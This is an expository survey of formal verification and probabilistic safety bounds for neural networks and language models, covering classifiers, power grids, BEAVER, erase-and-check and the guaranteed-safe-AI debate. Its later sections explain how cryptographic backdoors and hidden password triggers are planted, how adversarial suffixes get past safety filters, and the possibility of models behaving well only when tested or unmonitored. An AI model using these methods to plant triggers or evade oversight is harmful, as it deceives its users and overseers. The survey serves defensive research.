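The boxes came from 10,000 examples of toxic text. Kezins and colleagues first rotated the coordinates to fit the data, which makes the boxes tighter without affecting the scores. They tried one box around all the examples and several smaller boxes around clusters. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tested. They conclude that the classifiers have "safety holes".

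Kezins and colleagues proved that some point in the boxes scores below the threshold, but not that any text produces such a point. They say it is impossible to turn a failing activation back into a prompt, because the vector compresses the whole text. One could search for a prompt whose activation comes close, but they did not.

Their other evidence that the holes are real is that some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes already scored far below the thresholds, as the table shows. These are real failures, and it is reasonable to call them safety holes. But the single box contains all of these texts, so it had to fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 examples would have revealed the same failures without any box.

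| Classifier | Main threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful text | Harmful test texts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

A classifier would probably fail the test anyway if the box had hundreds of dimensions. GPT-2's final activation has 768 coordinates, and the worst corner of the box sets every one to its most harmful extreme at once. Suppose the coordinates were independent, each followed the same bell curve, and the score before the sigmoid were their sum. The lowest point in the box would then be about 28 times as far below the average as the lowest of the 10,000 actual examples, so even an excellent classifier could fail.

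The boxes also contain activations of harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on 100 other harmful texts and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new harmful texts, but only 56% of the test texts inside it were harmful. A low score at a point in this box may therefore be correct, since the point may represent a harmless text.

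For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the new harmful texts, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised this to 28% at best. These percentages measure the boxes' coverage; the classifier itself flagged all 100 harmful texts in its own test. Kezins and colleagues attribute the low coverage to Llama spreading harmful texts over a wide region. The number of coordinates may also explain part of it. With 9,900 examples, a new text has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the box's range on any given coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, the text would fall inside the box 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, but only 44% with Llama's 4,096.

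A successful proof would have been more informative than these failures. If the lowest score in a box were above the threshold, the classifier would flag every text whose activation falls inside the box, no matter how the earlier layers produced that activation. The proof would cover texts that nobody has written yet, but for Llama it would leave out about three quarters of new harmful ones.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful activations. If h is Gaussian, so is w · h + b, and a formula gives the probability that it exceeds the threshold. For instance, the probability is 84% if the average of w · h + b is one standard deviation above the threshold. The last column of the table shows the results, which they call certified coverage.

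These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but they differ considerably from how often the classifiers flagged real harmful texts. One possible reason is that Llama's distribution ignores correlations between coordinates. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raises its coverage from 55% to 100%, but the classifier then flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. Even at that threshold it misses the harmful text that scored 0.070, so the 100% is a rounded estimate and doesn't guarantee that the classifier flags every harmful text.

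### Compact proofs of a whole model

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a complete model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. The model is a small transformer that has to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one attention head, and its only other layers convert tokens into vectors and back. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, whose average accuracy was 99.92%. Accuracy is an average over inputs, but the proofs assume the worst about every part of the model they do not analyse in detail.

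They first studied how the model works. The head attends much more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4, and then copies what it attends to. This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, because attention takes a weighted average, a proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model handles all the relevant simplified sequences correctly, it also handles the original sequence correctly.

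Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. The table shows the approximate number of arithmetic operations each proof takes and the average accuracy it guarantees.

| Proof by Gross and colleagues | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
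| The same, with a cruder way of combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of the same kind of slack as in the example with a and b. Suppose we want to minimize f + g, where f = y and g = 0.1z − y, with y and z between 0 and 1. The separate minima, 0 and −1, add up to −1, but y cancels in the sum, so the true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this by averaging g over z, which gives 0.05 − y, and moving that average from g into f. Then f is always 0.05, g is 0.1z − 0.05, and their minima add up to 0.

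The same problem kept Gross and colleagues from making the proofs much shorter. The matrix that determines the head's attention is a product of four smaller matrices, and a single simple pattern accounts for almost all of it. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in deep networks.

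Later work has proved narrower claims about parts of transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a circuit, the part of a model that performs a particular task, and uses a solver to check whether it always makes the same decision as a short program. If it doesn't, the solver returns a counterexample. The paper also describes building the program into the model as its attention mechanism, which makes the claim easier to check. The paper does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

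Compact proofs need an explanation that covers nearly everything the model does, and two leading laboratories have moved away from looking for one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not express in words. Lindsey says the team changed its focus because developers have to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

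In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that networks are much easier to read than researchers had feared, and reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If the hypothesis is right, compact proofs could start from better explanations of the network, but they would still have to bound the effect of everything those explanations leave out.

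### Testing activations that may never occur

Some alignment researchers want to test unreachable activations deliberately. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, and its weights store the password in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse. Testers will almost certainly never find the prompt. But an activation inside the model has to change when the password matches, so testers who can set activations directly may trigger the misbehaviour without knowing the password. The same approach might reveal how a model would act in situations that testers cannot convincingly fake, such as when nobody is monitoring it.

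Relaxed adversarial training builds on this idea. Besides real inputs that cause bad behaviour, it trains the model on stand-ins for inputs, which may not correspond to any real text. In latent adversarial training, the stand-ins are altered activations:

1. Run the model on a prompt and stop at a chosen layer.
2. Use gradient ascent to find a small change to the activations that makes a harmful output more likely.
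3. Adjust the weights to make that output less likely despite the change.
4. Train on ordinary examples as well, so that the model stays useful.

If the model behaves well on every activation in a set that includes all the reachable ones, it behaves well on every allowed input. Gradient ascent can't establish that the model behaves well on the whole set, but an exact method could if the layers after the chosen one were simple enough to analyse.

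The main objection is that this training penalises the model for states that never occur. In the example with a = x and b = 1 − x, suppose the danger level is 0.5. An adversary that can set a and b freely will choose a = b = 1, which makes their product 1. Training could remove this apparent failure by halving the component's output everywhere. But the product never exceeded 0.25 in the real model, so the change makes the model's answers wrong without making it safer.

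How serious this is depends on where the adversary intervenes and how large a change it can make. At the last layer, where a score is w · h, a change of length ε can raise the score by ε‖w‖, so a large enough ε makes any model fail. A change at an earlier layer must pass through more of the model's own computation before it affects the score. Developers can give less weight to failures at activations unlike those the model normally produces, but training may then miss the rare states it was meant to find.

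Ladner and Althoff provide some related evidence, although they trained only a sparse autoencoder that interprets GPT-2 and left GPT-2 itself unchanged. They continued training the autoencoder with a penalty on the largest error it could make anywhere in a set of activations. This reduced the proved bound on its error at layer 6 by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active on an original sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 for every activation in the set. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

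## Which inputs and which behaviour to check in a language model

A solver needs a specification, a formal description of which inputs are allowed and which outputs count as failure. For aircraft and power grids, engineers can write both in physical units. For language models, nobody has a complete definition of a harmful answer, and there are far too many possible prompts to check them all.

### Aircraft and power grids

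Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network takes five physical inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is its output. The advice is either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

One property that Katz and colleagues proved for 41 of the 45 networks concerns a distant and much slower intruder. If the intruder is at least about 56,000 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The proof covers every combination of inputs in these ranges, whereas certifiers had previously relied on methods such as running 1.5 million simulated encounters.

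A score below 1,500 doesn't guarantee that the network will advise "clear of conflict", because another piece of advice may score lower. The property doesn't rule out a collision either, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and whether they follow the advice.

Writing such properties down precisely also took work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which still includes ACAS Xu, explains that the old file format for specifications had no well-defined syntax, so tools differed in what they accepted. The format also could not express properties that compare several runs of one network, such as "moving the intruder closer never lowers the score for clear of conflict". A new version released in 2026 fixes both problems.

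An exact worst case can be physically impossible if the input set is too broad. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, studied networks that label the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. For a small grid with a 300 MW wind farm, they computed the most wind power at which a network would still call some state safe. The true limit was 277.5 MW, but the exact maximum was about 292 MW for one network and 297 MW for another. The solver had set the other generation and the demand to zero, which would have forced one generator to absorb all the wind power, far outside its limits. After the researchers required generation to match demand within those limits, the answers fell to about 271 and 267 MW.

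When a power grid is close to its limits, a small change can make a safe state unsafe, so the right label can change too. Researchers in image classification usually assume that a tiny change to an image leaves the right label unchanged. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore used conventional simulations to check whether each change of label was a mistake. In one case, changing four generator settings by 0.5% of their ranges made a network wrongly label a safe state "unsafe". For text, no simulation can determine the right answer.

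Exact maxima can also be much worse than anything in a large sample. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020), networks predict the cheapest way to run a grid's generators when each customer's demand can vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Averaged over five trained networks for a grid with 118 buses (connection points), the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, while the worst the solver found was 510.8 MW. The worst cases were at the edges of the demand ranges. On three grids, narrowing the ranges to 68–92% reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

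Venzke and colleagues report a proof that no allowed demand overloads a line in a grid with 57 buses. However, across all their experiments, they fixed an average of 56.5% of the ReLUs as permanently on or off because those units never switched in the sampled data. The solver did not check any input that would switch one of these units, so the proof depends on no allowed demand doing so.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic grid model and proved bounds with α,β-CROWN. Their networks predict the voltage at every bus, from which they calculate the current in each line. By adding a penalty on CROWN's upper bounds, they trained a network for a 57-bus grid that provably never overloads a line.

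This proof covers the currents implied by the predicted voltages, but those voltages may not deliver exactly the power that customers demand. The match at individual buses averaged 98.4% on the 57-bus grid, but only 84.9% on a grid with 793 buses. The proved bounds were also looser for the larger grid. In the grid's standard unit of power, the worst violation of a generator's limits in the test data was 0.76, while the proved upper bound was 4.66. Without the special training, the worst violation in the test data was 0.75 and the bound was 3,820. Giraud and colleagues attribute the bound of 3,820 mainly to loose relaxations and limited computing time, so it is a poor guide to the true maximum.

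### A language model in a simulated world

A language model can have an equally clear specification if it acts in a small simulated world. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested models in games such as Frozen Lake. The model has to cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The check works as follows:

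1. Describe the starting position in a prompt and ask the model for a move.
2. Use the rules of the game to list every position that the move could lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new position until no new ones appear.
4. Calculate the exact probability of ever reaching a hole.

This works for a model of any size because it only requires running the model once for each reachable position. The model must give the same answer to the same prompt, which the researchers ensured by fixing its random seed, and its answers must not depend on earlier moves. The open models they tested generally did worse than small networks trained for these games.

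An exact result depends on having a short list of prompts and a simulator that defines failure. Frozen Lake has only 16 positions, and its rules count falling into a hole as failure. The result may no longer apply if the wording of the prompt changes.

### There is no small ball around a prompt

A general assistant has to handle whatever people type. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long.

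For images, researchers limit the inputs they check to small changes to a given photograph. Text has no limit as natural as this. Changing one word turns "how do I stop a fire?" into "how do I start a fire?", while a request translated into another language may share no words with the original but have the same meaning.

One approach is to consider only certain edits to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end. The defender runs the filter on the prompt as received, then with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions as harmful, the defender blocks the prompt.

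One of the 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through. The method is therefore certain to catch at least the share of harmful requests that the filter catches without an attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of a set of harmful prompts against such suffixes, and the method labelled 94% of safe prompts correctly.

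Checking for broader edits requires much more computation. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere, a received prompt of 30 tokens has 4,526 versions to check. More checks also increase the chance of blocking a harmless prompt, because the filter blocks a prompt after flagging just one version.

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages. The 92% was measured on one set of requests, and the filter may miss many others. The guarantee also covers only the filter's decisions, not whether the model would give a harmful answer.

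### Bounding the chance of a bad answer

Another approach is to fix the prompt and study every response the model might produce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad responses would give the exact probability of a bad response, but there are far too many responses to list.

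Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, find upper and lower bounds on this chance by exploring the most likely responses first. They need an oracle, a program that reads a complete response and decides whether it is acceptable. BEAVER keeps a list of unresolved sequences, which at first contains only the empty response, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable sequence on the list.
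2. If it is a complete response, ask the oracle whether it is acceptable.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and put all the extended sequences on the list.
4. Update the bounds. The chance of a bad answer is at least the total probability of the bad responses found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of everything unresolved.

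For example, suppose the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with probability 0.2 and "Maybe" with probability 0.1. BEAVER extends "Sorry" first, and the response ends there 90% of the time. The oracle accepts "Sorry" as a complete response, which has probability 0.63, so the chance of a bad answer is at most 0.37. BEAVER then extends "Sure", which ends there 75% of the time. If the oracle rejects "Sure", the chance of a bad answer is at least 0.15, so after three runs of the model the true value is between 0.15 and 0.37.

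The search stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance. The tolerance does not limit the gap between the bounds, because the probabilities of many unlikely sequences can add up to a large total. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search in the example stops at this point with a gap of 0.22.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. Any such method must extend every incomplete sequence whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those. But BEAVER doesn't necessarily narrow the bounds fastest. For example, extending a sequence with probability 0.1 that is certain to end at the next token narrows the bounds sooner than extending one with probability 0.2 that can continue in thousands of ways.

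They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: revealing an email address from a leaked collection, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each test had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke the failure. They called a prompt risky if the chance of failure was provably above 10%, and safe if it was provably 10% or less. The table's results are from a revised version of the paper.

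| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a method that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives valid bounds. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. On insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky, with about two thirds of the runs.

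The responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, or 16 in the privacy test. Longer responses are much harder to check, because a response's probability shrinks with its length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, every sequence falls below the tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. For a thousand-token response, nearly all the probability could remain unresolved.

The bounds are only as meaningful as the oracle used to classify the responses. For privacy, the oracle checks whether the response contains one of 3,294 addresses, which is exactly the failure the researchers wanted to measure. For toxicity, the oracle is another neural network that scores the text, so the bounds describe what that network classifies as toxic, including its mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle.

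BEAVER can also check whether a model's written reasoning reliably predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues collected reasoning in which a model had drafted code that the oracle accepted, then bounded the chance that the final answer would contain insecure code. This chance was provably above 10% in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, a risk that the reasoning alone would not have revealed.

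These results don't identify the worst prompt, because BEAVER bounds the chance of a bad answer for one prompt at a time. To draw a conclusion about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection were risky for every model. This bound describes how common risky prompts are in that collection, but a much worse prompt could exist inside or outside it.

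### Proving that a rare failure can happen

A well-trained model may give a harmful answer so rarely that neither sampling nor a search of its most likely responses finds one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) therefore directs the search towards harmful answers. The method averages the model's internal activations over example harmful responses and over harmless ones, then takes the difference between the two averages. The search favours probable sequences whose activations are similar to this difference. Whenever it finds a harmful sequence, it adds that sequence's probability to a running total.

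The total is a valid lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer even if the direction guides the search poorly, because the direction only determines where to search. The method assumes that a harmful response stays harmful however it continues, so the search can stop as soon as the oracle flags a response as harmful.

In one test of Nazeri and colleagues' search method, the prompt was a request to Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search gave a proven lower bound of 4 in 100 million on the chance of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced about 38 complete responses, none of them harmful, which puts the chance below 9.2% with 95% confidence. The range between these bounds is huge, and the search can't lower the upper one.

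The search did find a failure that testers would be unlikely to think of. In one experiment, a model sometimes began its answer with the odd token "IAA", and when it did, the rest of the answer was harmful. Developers can use such examples to retrain the model.

In the Wi-Fi test, the oracle classified an answer as harmful if it contained any of three names, including Scapy, a common tool for analysing network traffic. An answer that mentioned Scapy while warning that hacking is illegal would be classified as harmful. The proved probability is correct for this rule, but it may not measure how often the model gives an answer that would help a burglar.

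### Estimates without a guarantee

Proved bounds may be too loose to be useful, so some researchers aim for good estimates instead. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first on prompts drawn from a chosen distribution. They used about 4 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

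The more accurate method was importance sampling, which generates prompts that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the output occurs exactly when a certain word appears in the prompt, which happens once in a million prompts. If we include the word in half the prompts we generate, half of them cause the output. Each of those prompts is 500,000 times as common as it would normally be, so we divide one half by 500,000 to get the correct probability of one in a million.

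The other method fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output, without looking for a prompt that causes it. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but both were better than ordinary sampling.

Neither method proves a bound. In the example, if a second word also causes the output and the altered prompts rarely contain it, the estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the calculation will show it. Nazeri and colleagues criticise this line of work for giving no guarantee of accuracy. Wu and Hilton's longer-term aim was to reduce such an estimate during training, which could make a model less likely to misbehave even on prompts that nobody has found. An estimate may be useful for that purpose without a proof, provided that training doesn't just lower the estimate while leaving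 the model as likely to misbehave as before.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to large-scale use. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a sample, then used the highest probabilities to predict the maximum among many more prompts. This assumes that the additional prompts come from the same source as the sample, which would not be true of prompts from an attacker with a secret password.

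### Hidden triggers

Exact methods are most useful when someone has deliberately hidden a failure in the model, for example behind a secret password. If the password is ten random tokens, an accurate estimate of how often the model misbehaves would be too close to zero to reveal the trigger, but a proof that no allowed prompt causes the behaviour would rule out any such trigger.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it control a network's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that no efficient method can detect every backdoor, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to plant one.

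The first backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker takes any classifier and adds a component that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, and changes the output if it finds one. The attacker can sign almost any image by altering it slightly. Because nobody else can forge a signature, someone who can only run the network has no realistic chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. Inspecting the weights, however, may reveal the extra component.

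The second method hides the backdoor even from people who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from truly random weights would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can change the network's answer by changing the input slightly.

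The theorem implies that any fast, sound verifier must fail to certify nearly all honest networks of this kind, even the safe ones. A sound verifier can never prove that a network with the backdoor has no such harmful inputs, because the claim is false. If a fast, sound verifier could regularly prove this for honest networks, running it would reveal the backdoor, which contradicts the theorem.

An exact solver would still find the trigger if it ran for long enough. But an attacker can produce hard-to-verify ReLU networks at will, whereas the NP-hardness results only guarantee that such networks exist.

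The result applies only if the attacker controls how the network is built, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger form of undetectability only for simple networks. The second method fails if the developer can prove that the random weights came from a trusted source. Most backdoors don't use cryptography, so ordinary methods may find them. For example, comparing weights detected the black-diamond trigger in a small image classifier because the designers had a clean earlier version to compare with.

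Language models can contain similar mechanisms. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a transformer that even a defender with full access to the weights could not activate. The defender might still notice that part of the network looks unusual.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for some tasks. If the right answers follow a simple mathematical rule, one can work out the answer for a given input by running the network on several random inputs instead and combining the results, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the network. The method requires knowing the form of the right answers, which is rarely possible for a general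 assistant.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should aim for proofs of safety nonetheless. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. They propose a system with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
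- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cover only a small part of what an AI may encounter, and that a capable AI might behave well only while people are testing it. Engineers in fields such as aviation must already give quantitative evidence that a design is safe before anyone uses it. Writing the models and proofs would take enormous effort, but AI systems could do much of it. People would not have to trust those systems, because a small, well-understood program can check the proofs.

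Critics reply that a verifier is easier to build than an accurate description of the world for it to use. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so its practical value depends on how accurately they describe the real world. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equally good ones for a human body or a society, or could measure the current state of either precisely enough to use them.

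The objection is strongest for systems that talk to people. Suppose we want to prove that an assistant's answer to a chemistry question will not lead to anyone's death. The same answer may help a student pass an exam or help a poisoner, so the world model would have to predict who will read it, what they already know and what they will do. We can check whether the answer contains prohibited words or whether a classifier flags it, but neither check proves that the answer will not lead to a death.

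Supporters accept part of this. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a world model, and that the model can include uncertainty about how the world works. A cautious model might allow for every outcome that scientists consider plausible. Making a particular system safer also doesn't require defining all harm. For example, a grid controller needs limits on voltages and currents, which engineers already have.

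The reply is convincing for a controller with a narrow task, but doesn't fully answer the objection for a general assistant. A model that allows for every plausible human reaction would probably include some that lead from a harmless answer to disaster, so the verifier would reject almost everything. One could restrict the assistant to tasks with clear specifications, such as writing software that provably meets a stated requirement, but that would exclude much of what people use assistants for. Developers who accept the restriction would also have to compete with others who don't.

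The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave Dalrymple a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the three parts and try them in areas such as energy.

By late 2026, the parts of the proposal had advanced at very different speeds. AI systems had become extremely good at writing proofs that a computer can check, as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows. This progress supports one of the proposal's boldest predictions. Verifiers for neural networks had also improved, and the work on power grids, which uses a physical model, explicit limits and proved bounds, comes close to what Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. For language models, the comparable results cover games with a few positions and responses of about 32 tokens. Their specifications are either the rules of a game or an imperfect proxy for harm, such as a list of words or another neural network.

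Better proof-writing does not solve this problem, and it makes specification mistakes matter more. Engineers could tell that the solver's first answers for wind power were too high because they knew how a grid works and could calculate the true limit. No such independent calculation exists for a proof about an assistant's effect on society.
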